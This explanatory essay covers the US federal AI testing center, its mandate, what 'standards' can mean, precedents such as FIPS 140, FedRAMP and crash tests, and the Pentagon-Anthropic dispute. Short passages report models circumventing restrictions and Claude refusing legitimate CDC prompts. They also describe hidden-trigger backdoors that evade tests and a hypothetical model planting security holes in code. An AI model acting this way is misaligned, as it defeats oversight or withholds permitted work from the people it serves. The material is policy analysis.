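# What "national security standards" can mean for commercial AI models in the United States

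## The federal center for testing AI and its mandate

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute, a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was the federal government's body for testing AI. The new Center remained in NIST and took over much of the Institute's work. CAISI examines commercial AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for abilities that could threaten national security, and helps write guidance for the companies that build them.

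The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "standards" in two opposite senses in consecutive sentences. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He then gave CAISI the job of ensuring that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

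Lutnick's two sentences use "standards" in different senses. In the first, "these standards" can only mean the censorship and regulations that the government had imposed and would now lift. In the second, standards are requirements that a product has to meet. Both senses concern national security, and Lutnick objected to rules that used security as a pretext, so the two sentences are consistent only if somebody can tell a real security requirement from a sham one. Lutnick didn't explain how to tell them apart or name a document that lists the real ones. The word "remain" is also odd, because it implies that the systems already meet the standards.

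### What NIST can and cannot do

NIST (2026) describes itself as the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards. Much of its work has little to do with AI. It calibrates instruments, keeps official time and supplies reference materials, which are samples of known composition that laboratories can use to check their equipment.

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a new drug off the market because a statute makes it illegal to sell one without the agency's approval. Congress has given NIST no such power over AI models. The Center can test a model, share what it found with the developer and the rest of the government, and publish its findings, but it cannot license a model, order changes to it or stop its release.

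When Lutnick spoke of "ensuring" that AI systems stay secure, he promised more than CAISI could deliver by itself. The Center could not penalize a developer that withheld a model or ignored the test results. Another body would have to do that. One candidate is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is also in the Commerce Department and has legal power to enforce export controls. Lutnick's announcement listed it among the offices that CAISI would work with. Another is the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government and can reject a product without any regulatory power. NIST reports a memorandum between the Center and that agency to support the evaluation of AI during federal procurement. Others would rather have Congress act. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* sets out the position of an advocacy group that welcomed the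 new Center and asked lawmakers to give it resources and authority.

### Frontier models, evaluations and safeguards

Most of the worry about AI and national security concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. As newer models improve, a model can drop out of this category within a year even if it hasn't changed.

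An evaluation is a structured test of such a model. It can measure what the model is able to do, for example by giving it a program with a known flaw and checking whether it can break in. It can measure what the model tends to do, for example by giving it a chance to cheat on a task and counting how often it cheats. It can also measure how well the model's safeguards work.

Safeguards keep users from capabilities that a model has. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they run filters that block dangerous questions or answers. These measures leave the underlying ability in place but make it harder to measure. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns that the refusal works but very little about whether the model could explain it without the safeguard. For this reason, companies frequently give the Center versions of their models with the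 safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST (2026) explained when it announced new agreements with developers that May.

A test of the stripped version shows roughly what someone could get from the model by stealing it or finding a way around its refusals. A test of the finished product shows what an ordinary customer can get. The same model could do badly on the first test and well on the second, and Lutnick's phrase about systems that are "secure to our national security standards" does not specify which version has to pass.

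### Three names

The Biden administration founded the Institute in 2023. PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute*, which summarizes a report in the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, described the Institute as an office to understand and define the risks inherent in AI systems and advise on reducing them.

"Standards" seems to have been a late addition to the name. Five days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that still included "Safety". By 3 June, the name included neither "Safety" nor "Leadership". One of Axios's sources said that an early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before.

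The third name came out of a change of vocabulary across the whole executive branch. President Trump announced on 22 September 2026, as Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported, that official documents would call AI "super intelligence". A week later, on 29 September, he signed the order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The switch happened within two weeks of the order, because Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was already using the new name on 12 October. (The Center has had no permanent head since its director resigned in July, as Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported, and by November, according to ABC News'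 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its staff were reporting to the White House.)

The stated reason is the one the White House gave for the government as a whole, that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That is a reason for dropping the word "artificial", but it has no bearing on what the Center should test.

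The new term can easily mislead because researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect far beyond human abilities. In federal documents, "SI" means exactly what "AI" meant before, because the order borrows the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces that definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, and so probably includes a modern spam filter.

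*AI by any other name?*, Dickey's analysis for privacy professionals, calls the immediate change linguistic and notes that agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations and contracts. Statutes also still use "AI". The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, which ran out in late November, to propose legislation on a federal definition of the new term. The Center's older guidance uses "AI", while a draft now open for public comment, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, uses "SI" for the same systems. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with the other means available.

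### The six tasks

NIST's official description of the Center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the six tasks that Lutnick announced in June 2025, almost word for word. NIST changed "AI" to "SI" throughout and, in two places, replaced a reference to its Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff".

Two of the Center's six tasks involve testing. The first is to make voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and to lead evaluations of capabilities "that may pose risks to national security". The second is to work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies to develop evaluation methods and conduct evaluations. This second task matters because NIST is a civilian measurement agency, and much of the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons,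 pathogens and offensive hacking is held by those other departments.

One of the Center's tasks is to write advice on testing how secure AI systems are and on making them more secure. The same task includes helping industry with voluntary standards, which are published rules or methods that nobody is legally required to follow. "Security" here most naturally means protecting the AI system itself, so that outsiders cannot steal it, tamper with it or disable it. The testing tasks address the harm that a model's abilities could do to other people. A model that is well protected against theft could still be very good at helping a paying customer attack a power grid.

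Two more of the Center's tasks deal largely with foreign systems. The first is to compare the capabilities of American AI with those of "adversary" AI, and to track the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The second is to look for security holes and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, hidden ways of making a system misbehave on cue. This work has mostly involved Chinese models. NIST lists assessments of models from the companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

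The Center's last task is to represent American interests abroad. It is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. This task is closer to trade policy than to measurement. It is also slightly awkward for the Center, which examines American models for dangers but must argue abroad against rules that foreign governments may justify by citing those dangers.

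The phrase "national security standards" does not appear in any of the six tasks. NIST mentions only voluntary standards that industry develops with its help and international standards that America is supposed to dominate. Neither is a bar that commercial systems have to meet, which is what Lutnick described. The closest task is testing capabilities that may pose risks to national security, but somebody still has to decide which results are acceptable, and NIST does not give that decision to the Center.

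### Two limits on the testing

NIST requires the evaluations that the Center leads to be unclassified and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The first limit is looser than it sounds. The agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. The limit and the agreements are consistent if the Center leads the unclassified work and either joins in or hands over when the work becomes secret. Even then, if the national security standards rely on secret knowledge to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones, the Center's public documents will not show where that line is. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, already moves in this direction. Its section on deploying frontier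 models opens with instructions to the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security.

NIST does not define "demonstrable." It could mean that somebody has already demonstrated the risk, or that a test could demonstrate it in principle. Cyberattack fits either reading, since a tester can have a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in. For biology, no responsible evaluator will have a novice make a dangerous pathogen to test a model's advice, so evaluators have to infer the real danger from stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory technique or work with harmless organisms. On a strict reading, biosecurity would hardly count as demonstrable, yet it is one of NIST's own three examples, so the looser reading is presumably the right one.

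The word was probably meant to exclude risks supported mainly by theoretical arguments, especially the fear that a future model might escape its developers' control. It is unclear whether it does, because "such as" leaves the list open and evaluators can also stage small versions of that scenario by giving a model a chance to get around its restrictions and seeing whether it does.

### What the Center kept from the Institute

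The Center inherited most of its working methods from the Institute, which already relied on voluntary agreements and signed its first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Like the Center, the Institute wrote guidelines and published drafts for comment. It also ran a joint test with its British counterpart before a model's release. The two bodies have since tested together again, by which time the British one had also been renamed, replacing "Safety" with "Security". A statement carried by MacKenzie described the June 2025 change as a continuation of the Institute's "core mission under a new name", which seems about right for testing.

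The Institute's work on national security also predates Lutnick. In November 2024, it set up the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies, to study what AI models could mean for national security. Evaluators now give the Center their feedback through this taskforce.

The most visible loss is the word "safety", which appears in none of the six tasks. The National (2026) reported that NIST's wider consortium of outside organisations had also dropped the word, changing its name from the AI Safety Consortium to the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST attributed the change to the group's "newly expanded goals", which include innovation and adoption. The consortium's six task groups nonetheless work on measurement and evaluation, so its work, like the center's, has changed less than its name.

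The narrower range of risks probably matters more. An office for understanding the risks inherent in AI could examine almost any harm, including discrimination, fraud or an accident in a hospital. The Center's instructions are to focus on national security and on risks it can demonstrate, so a developer whose model treats job applicants unfairly has little to fear from its evaluations.

In exchange, the Center took on the foreign work. All the assessments of Chinese models in NIST's record date from after June 2025. International cooperation has also changed, though less than one might expect given the Center's task of fending off foreign regulation. Under Biden, the Commerce and State Departments convened the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The network still publishes advice on how to evaluate models, now as the International Network for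 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

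## What the word "standard" can mean

Lutnick's phrase "national security standards" sounds compulsory, but the law doesn't settle whether he meant it that way, because American and international texts define "standard" differently. Under one of the main definitions, compliance with a standard is always voluntary.

That definition comes from the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty meant to stop countries from using product rules to keep out imports. In the treaty, a standard is a document from a recognized body that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for products, "with which compliance is not mandatory". If people have to comply, the document is a technical regulation. The treaty makes this distinction only for its own purposes, and the vocabulary it borrows from the international standards bodies allows a standard to be either mandatory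 or voluntary. The distinction is still useful here, although the treaty leaves out services and so may not cover a model that customers use over the internet.

American law sorts standards mainly by who wrote them. The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* defines technical standards as "performance-based or design-specific technical specifications and related management systems practices". It requires federal agencies to use standards produced by voluntary consensus bodies, unless this would conflict with other law or be "otherwise impractical". An agency that makes an exception must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House.

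Circular A-119 (OMB 2016) tells agencies how to apply the act. Its definition of a standard includes test methods, terminology, sampling procedures and labels, but excludes codes of ethics. A voluntary consensus standard must come from a process that is open to interested parties, is not dominated by any single interest, and provides due process and a way to appeal. Consensus means general agreement, so one company can't block a standard on its own. A standard that the government develops for its own use without such a process is a "government-unique standard", which agencies are supposed to avoid when a suitable consensus standard exists.

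Suppose the Commerce Department required every commercial model to score below a secret limit on a hacking test. The WTO would call that limit a technical regulation, and OMB would call it a government-unique standard. It could never be a consensus standard, because outsiders couldn't read it or object to it. The 1995 act probably wouldn't prevent the requirement, since the act's exception for "impractical" consensus standards covers any that would fail to meet the agency's needs. But American law defaults to standards that industry helps to write, and someone would have to justify departing from that default.

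### One test and five kinds of standard

People who argue about AI use "standard" to mean at least five things: a measurement standard, a guideline, a voluntary consensus standard, a threshold and a technical regulation. One hypothetical test can show how they differ. A laboratory collects 100 programs, each with a security flaw that only the laboratory knows about, and asks a model to find the flaws.

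In much of NIST's older work, a measurement standard is a physical thing, such as a reference material. For a model, it would be a fixed set of programs and a fixed procedure for running the test. The procedure would have to specify how long the model gets, which tools it may use, how many attempts it has and what counts as finding a flaw. A model that finds 40 flaws with one attempt at each program might find 65 with ten attempts, so two competent laboratories could report very different scores for the same model. A measurement standard makes their scores comparable, but it doesn't require anyone to run the test or set an acceptable score. OMB advises agencies that mainly empirical methods of measurement and testing ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content.

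A guideline, or best practice, is advice on doing the job well. It might recommend that developers run the test before they release a model, try a version with the safeguards reduced, and keep the 100 programs off the internet so that the next model doesn't learn the answers in training. The WTO's definition of a standard includes guidelines, so the legal distinction is slight, but in practice a guideline usually leaves too much to judgment for anyone to fail it. NIST's guidance on evaluating models is this kind of advice, and developers don't have to follow it.

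If a standards body took up the test, it would produce a voluntary consensus standard. Developers, security firms, academics and agencies would debate the procedure, answer objections and publish a list of requirements. This would take longer than writing a guideline, but a developer could then claim to have tested its model according to the standard, and a customer could check the claim. The standard would bind only developers that chose to make the claim or promised in a contract to comply.

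A threshold is a point on the scale, say 60 flaws. None of the three legal texts defines the term, but OMB comes close when it leaves regulators to determine "the level of acceptable risk" while urging them to use test methods from voluntary standards. Engineers can work out how to count flaws reliably, but how many are too many depends on who would use the model and how much danger the country will accept, which is a political question as much as a technical one.

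This threshold is harder to set than most because a high score has benefits as well as risks. A model that finds 60 flaws would help a company repair its software, but it would help a gang break into that software too. The threshold also has no effect until somebody attaches a consequence to it, such as a duty to notify the government or a limit on who may use the model.

Under a technical regulation, the law sets the consequence. Congress, or an agency it had authorized, could forbid the release of any model that finds more than 60 flaws unless its safeguards limit an ordinary customer to finding fewer than 20. Every developer subject to the law would have to comply or face a penalty. The regulation would still need a measurement standard to set the number of attempts, because a developer that could choose that number could often choose whether its model passed.

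The imaginary regulation specifies a result and lets developers choose the safeguards. OMB tells agencies to prefer such performance standards, where feasible, to standards that prescribe a design. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps 2018), NIST's primer on checking products against standards, illustrates the difference with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand, while a design standard might require copper of a certain gauge and so rule out stainless steel. The case for performance standards is even stronger for AI, because a rule requiring a particular kind of filter could be obsolete within a year.

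### Who checks, and how

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product or organization meets a stated requirement. In Carnahan and Phelps' account, someone first tests, inspects or audits the product. Someone then reviews the evidence and issues an attestation, a statement that the product meets the requirement. Repeat checks, called surveillance, may follow to make sure the statement is still true.

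A test doesn't include an attestation. The Center's tasks set no requirement, so the Center could report that a model found 65 flaws but not that the model passed.

The weakest form of attestation is self-declaration, in which the supplier vouches for its own product, usually based on its own tests. Carnahan and Phelps write that it generally suits products whose failure would do little harm, or markets with suitable penalties or a way to remove bad products. Frontier models don't fit these conditions well. The feared harms are large, and although a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, it can't withdraw one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) people have downloaded.

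In second-party assessment, the buyer checks the product. An agency acts as a second party when, before signing a contract, it tries to make a chatbot leak confidential files. According to StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, a buyer can test a product, but only a third party can certify it. A third party is an organization independent of both the maker and the user.

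Third parties also make mistakes and may want to please the companies that pay them, so accreditation bodies examine the laboratories and certifiers. Accreditation may be a long way off for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, because an accreditor can't judge whether a laboratory runs a test competently until people agree on how to run it.

How binding a standard is and how strictly anyone checks it are separate matters. Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, is voluntary, but Carnahan and Phelps note that it relies on independent certification. Car safety rules are binding, but carmakers themselves certify that their cars comply.

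Even a strict check shows only whether a product meets the requirement, and the requirement may leave out important risks. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not of the heating element. A certificate for a model's ability to find software flaws could have the same gap if the test didn't cover whether the model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

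### FIPS 140 and encryption

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the encryption keys. US agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use modules that meet a Federal Information Processing Standard called FIPS 140. NIST writes the standard, but the Secretary of Commerce made the first version mandatory by signing it, according to an older NIST page about the program. A Commerce Secretary therefore has a way to make a security standard binding on federal agencies, but not on companies that sell to other customers. The military and intelligence agencies set separate rules for the government's national security systems.

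The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements for modules from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and its test requirements from a companion document. A vendor takes its module to an independent laboratory accredited by NIST. The laboratory tests the module and submits the results to NIST and its Canadian partner, which review them and issue the certificate.

A vendor whose module fails can still sell it to private customers, but not to federal agencies for protecting sensitive data. If someone finds a problem later, NIST can remove the certificate from the active list, and it also investigates how the laboratory tested the module. The possibility of an investigation gives the laboratory a reason to be careful even though the vendor is its customer.

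The main weakness of FIPS 140 is that validation is slow. *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, an ABI Research market-research note on makers of encryption hardware, reports that validation can easily cost more than $200,000, including consultants, and take 18 to 30 months. These figures are a commercial estimate, but NIST (2025) also describes the process as "heavily manual" and too slow to keep up with the industry. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Kent, Fussell and colleagues, describes a project to automate some of the work.

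The delays became acute in 2026, when all remaining certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to a "historical" list on 21 September. Under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, agencies can use historical modules only in existing applications. In July, FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that approves cloud services, counted 285 modules in review and another 234 in laboratory testing. It told cloud companies they could switch to a module with the new certificate, keep their old one, or move early to a new one still awaiting certification. Companies that chose either of the last two options were to record the choice as an open vulnerability.

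A frontier model that spent 18 months in this process would be out of date before it was certified. More staff and better software could shorten the wait, but they wouldn't solve the more basic problem that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model can do. A laboratory can check a cryptographic module against a list because the module does a narrow job that its designers specify in full. FIPS 140 is a better precedent for the slower-changing equipment around a model, such as the hardware that protects the keys to its weights.

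### FedRAMP and cloud services

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, splits the work among more parties. NIST maintains a large catalog of security controls, such as limits on who can log in and rules for fixing known flaws. The General Services Administration runs FedRAMP, which selects the controls a cloud service needs and requires more of them for services that hold more sensitive data. Traditionally, an independent assessor paid by the cloud company then tests whether the controls work. An official at a federal agency reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and other agencies can reuse the evidence. At least one proposal for frontier AI would copy this division of labor.

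A company that fails to meet the standard loses federal customers, or never gets them, but can still sell to the public. That can be a serious loss for a cloud provider that hopes to do a lot of business with the government, while a small developer with no federal business would lose nothing.

FedRAMP handles change better than FIPS 140 does. An authorized company has to keep monitoring its service, report weaknesses and put significant changes through a set procedure. A weakness doesn't automatically end the authorization, provided the company tracks and deals with it. Similarly, FedRAMP's advice about the encryption backlog left companies to manage the risk of whichever option they chose. This arrangement would be much easier to apply to a model that changes every few months than a certificate for one fixed version.

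FedRAMP covers the security of a system, not the danger of its abilities. A company could replace its model with one twice as good at finding software flaws without changing who can log in, where it stores data or how it encrypts its backups. An assessor who rechecked the controls would get nearly the same results. FedRAMP is a good precedent for dividing up the work and for continuous checking, but somebody would have to write new requirements about capabilities.

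### Crash tests

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. In one of the tests, a car carrying belted dummies crashes into a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour. A formula estimates the risk of injury from sensor readings in each dummy's head, and the result must not exceed 700. The formula and test procedure are a measurement standard, and 700 is a threshold. Because a statute bans the sale of noncompliant cars, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are technical regulations in WTO terms, despite their name.

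In the United States, car manufacturers decide what testing their cars need and certify the cars themselves, without government approval before sale. NHTSA later buys some of the cars from dealers and pays laboratories to crash them. If the cars fail, the manufacturer has to recall them and fix them for free, and may also have to pay civil penalties. Self-certification is tolerable here because the test is public and precise, the agency does its own checks, and a false certificate can be very expensive.

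NHTSA also crashes cars for its five-star safety ratings, which have no failing grade. A car that meets the legal minimum can go on sale with one star, though buyers will see the rating on the window sticker. The Center could publish comparable ratings of AI models without new regulatory power, but it would need the developers' help to test versions with the safeguards removed.

Self-certification would suit frequent releases, since a developer wouldn't have to wait for government approval. Recalls would work for models that run on a company's own servers, but not for downloaded weights. Testing is the bigger obstacle, because the crash-test barrier is the same for every car, while people who want to misuse a model keep trying new approaches, including ones no tester has thought of. A car that passes will probably protect its passengers about as well next year, but a model's safeguards might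 fail the day after the test because somebody has posted a new way around them.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

FIPS 140 and FedRAMP get their force from federal purchasing. OMB counts writing a standard into a purchase as one way an agency "uses" it. Purchasing lets agencies move quickly, but it gives them no leverage over a developer that doesn't need their money.

Private buyers can set conditions too. A bank might require its AI supplier to hold a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. No law requires the certificate, but a supplier that signs the contract and doesn't get one can face a claim for damages. A standard can spread widely through an industry this way, as each large customer passes the requirement on to its suppliers.

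A government can also write a voluntary standard into law by naming it in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The document stays the same, but following it becomes mandatory. This saves the agency from drafting technical requirements. However, standards bodies often hold the copyright and charge for copies, so people may have to pay to read a rule that binds them. OMB asks agencies to weigh that cost and to work with the standards body on access.

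Incorporation also tends to tie a regulation to one edition of a standard. When the standards body publishes a new edition, the regulation usually refers to the old one until the agency amends it. OMB tells agencies to review incorporated standards every three to five years, or sooner if safety or new technology makes it urgent. That schedule is often adequate for water pipes, but a test of how well a model finds flaws could be difficult when an agency adopts it and trivial for every leading model by the first review.

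Courts can give a voluntary standard some force even if no agency or customer has adopted it. Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard is useful but not conclusive evidence of what reasonable care would have been. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for losses in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did without them. An industry therefore can't protect itself completely by agreeing on a low standard. Meeting a government standard doesn't always protect a company either. Under the federal auto safety law, for example, compliance doesn't exempt a manufacturer from negligence suits.

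Negligence suits would be a slow and uncertain way to enforce a national security standard. The victim of a cyberattack would have to find out that the attackers had used a particular model, and then show that the model made a difference and that following the standard would have prevented the harm. A suit would also come only after the attack, which the standard is meant to prevent.

A company that falsely claims to meet a standard takes a more immediate risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims even where the standard is voluntary. In 2016 Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold software to dentists, agreed to pay $250,000 to settle the commission's charges that it had advertised industry-standard encryption while using something weaker. If the customer is the government, the False Claims Act allows triple damages, and a whistleblower can bring the case. The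 rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts.

These penalties depend on what a company has claimed, so they can make developers more honest without making them more careful. A developer that never claims to have run the test on 100 programs can't be penalized for lying about it. The threat of penalties works best when a customer or regulator requires a written statement.

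### Judging whether a standard works

A standard can have force and still do no good. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) found no formal or shared method for measuring whether developing standards promotes innovation and trust. NIST published the report, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the agency's views. An earlier draft, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024), quoted NIST's observation that most standards bodies don't track the impact of their standards after finishing them.

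Lane proposes that people who want a standard begin with a "theory of change", an explicit account of how the standard is meant to achieve its goals. A committee draws on experts' time and existing research to produce a published document, but the document achieves nothing until people adopt it. Lane told GovCIO Media & Research, in *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, that people who just ask for standards will get a lot of them, "but that doesn't mean they'll be adopted". Lane therefore treats adoption as the main outcome to measure, and innovation, lower costs and trustworthy systems as further goals. Lane suggests looking for evidence of adoption in download counts, citations, surveys and the published material of companies that might be using the standard.

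The other half of Lane's method is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the standard. Suppose companies had 100 serious incidents in the year before they adopted a new security standard and 60 in the year after. If incidents at similar companies without the standard fell from 100 to 70 over the same period, the standard accounts for only about 10 of the 40 fewer incidents. A fair comparison is hard because companies that volunteer for a standard may have been more careful to begin with. Lane therefore recommends collecting data before the standard takes effect and comparing the changes in the two groups, rather than just their final results.

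This is ordinary program evaluation, which has a good record in medicine and development economics, but Lane acknowledges that nobody has applied it to AI standards. The report's worked examples involve matching records from different databases, where errors are common and easy to count. National security standards would be much harder to evaluate. So few companies build frontier models that there may be no comparison group, and the worst outcomes are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that a standard prevented anything. Adoption would be easier to measure, but it wouldn't show whether a standard improved security, because every leading American developer could adopt the test on 100 programs while attackers used an untested foreign model.

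## What national security can require of an AI model

American officials have asked for at least five different things from AI models on national security grounds, and a model can easily satisfy one while failing another.

| Requirement | What it protects | Against whom | What a test would observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous help | The public and critical infrastructure | Users planning a cyber, biological or chemical attack | How far the model helps with attack tasks, with and without its safeguards |
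| A protected model | The weights, the model's behavior and its availability | Thieves, saboteurs and rivals who copy it | Whether a skilled team can steal, alter, disable or imitate it |
| Fitness for military and intelligence use | Soldiers, analysts and their missions | Errors, refusals and interference by the supplier | How often the model completes realistic government tasks |
| No backdoor or foreign influence | Anyone who relies on the model's output | The developer, or a government behind it | Whether the output changes with a hidden trigger or a political topic |
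| Operator control | The developer, the customer and bystanders | The model itself | Whether it exceeds its permissions, and whether people notice and can stop it |

### What the tests would have to show

The Center's mandate is mostly about the help a model could give someone trying to cause harm. Testers can measure this by giving the model an attack task directly, or by comparing how well people do with the model against how well others do without it. Neither method shows who will use the model once it is on sale, so developers who want to keep the ability in the model for defenders have to control who gets access to it.

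Protecting the model itself is closer to ordinary computer security. A thief who copies the weights gets the model's abilities and can train away its refusals. A saboteur might add corrupted examples to the training data or take the model offline when people need it. Attacks can also be physical. Iranian drone strikes cut power to Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates earlier in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. A developer can hire a team to try the digital attacks, but the model's score on a hacking or biology test doesn't show how well the defenses hold.

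Someone can use distillation to imitate a strong model without access to its weights. The copier sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Encryption and locked doors don't prevent this, because the copier uses the product as a customer would. The developer has to detect the copying from the volume and pattern of the questions, which the copier can spread over thousands of accounts. To test the defenses, a team could pose as customers and measure how many answers it collects before the developer cuts it off, and how much those answers improve its own model.

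The White House said in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories had sent millions of queries to American models to distill them, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Some of this is a commercial grievance. The security argument is stronger when the copied abilities are dangerous, because a copy can acquire them without the original's safeguards, and the American developer cannot control who uses it.

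To judge a model's fitness, testers would give it the work that a soldier or analyst does, such as translating intercepted messages or sorting satellite photographs. They would count wrong answers, breakdowns and refusals, and check whether the supplier could switch the model off.

Backdoors are hard to find because whoever plants one chooses the trigger. If a model writes sound code except when the prompt contains a particular phrase, testers who never type that phrase will see nothing wrong, so passing the tests is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Political influence is easier to detect because testers can ask the model the same questions in several languages and compare its answers with those of other models.

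Operator control concerns whether the model itself stays within the limits set by its operators, who are the developer's staff during training and testing and the customer afterwards. Testers might give the model a task and a chance to exceed its permissions, such as a password left in a file, and watch what it does. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, lists evidence that advanced models had circumvented their restrictions as one reason the Trump administration became more cautious. A model can circumvent its restrictions when nobody has tampered with it or asked for anything harmful, so the other four tests could easily miss this behavior.

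### Three hard cases

In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of their prompts. They were using the ordinary commercial version, and its developer, Anthropic, worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The CDC studies dangerous diseases, so its scientists may well ask questions that a developer would want the model to refuse if a stranger asked them. The same refusal would correctly count as a success in a test for dangerous help and as a defect in a test of fitness for use.

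Developers usually solve this problem by making one version for the public and another for vetted users. A standard therefore has to specify which version it covers and who will have access to that version. The version for vetted users has fewer safeguards, so the developer also has to protect it from theft.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first month of testing, The Next Web reported, and Anthropic at first shared it only with a limited group of partners. If Mythos were impossible to steal, it would pass every test of its own protection, but that protection would not stop a customer with an account from misusing its dangerous abilities.

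A weak foreign model with a backdoor has the opposite profile. For example, a hospital chain might use a model to write routine software, and the model might plant a security hole whenever the code handles patient records. Even if the model couldn't help with any serious attack, it would be dangerous because of where people have installed it. A threshold based on capability would miss this model but cover a strong American model with no backdoor. The two pose different kinds of risk, so no single scale can rank them.

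### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The conflict between refusals and fitness led to a lawsuit in 2026. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The terms of use for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

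At first the Pentagon saw no security risk in these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received FedRAMP authorization at the program's highest level, and in July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. None of these decisions settled whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its product.

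That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too risky to use with treating it as essential to national defense.

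Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier that can forbid a lawful use has a kind of veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that Anthropic had no objection. In a four-page memo, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model in the middle of a war, and that the model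 might contain backdoors.

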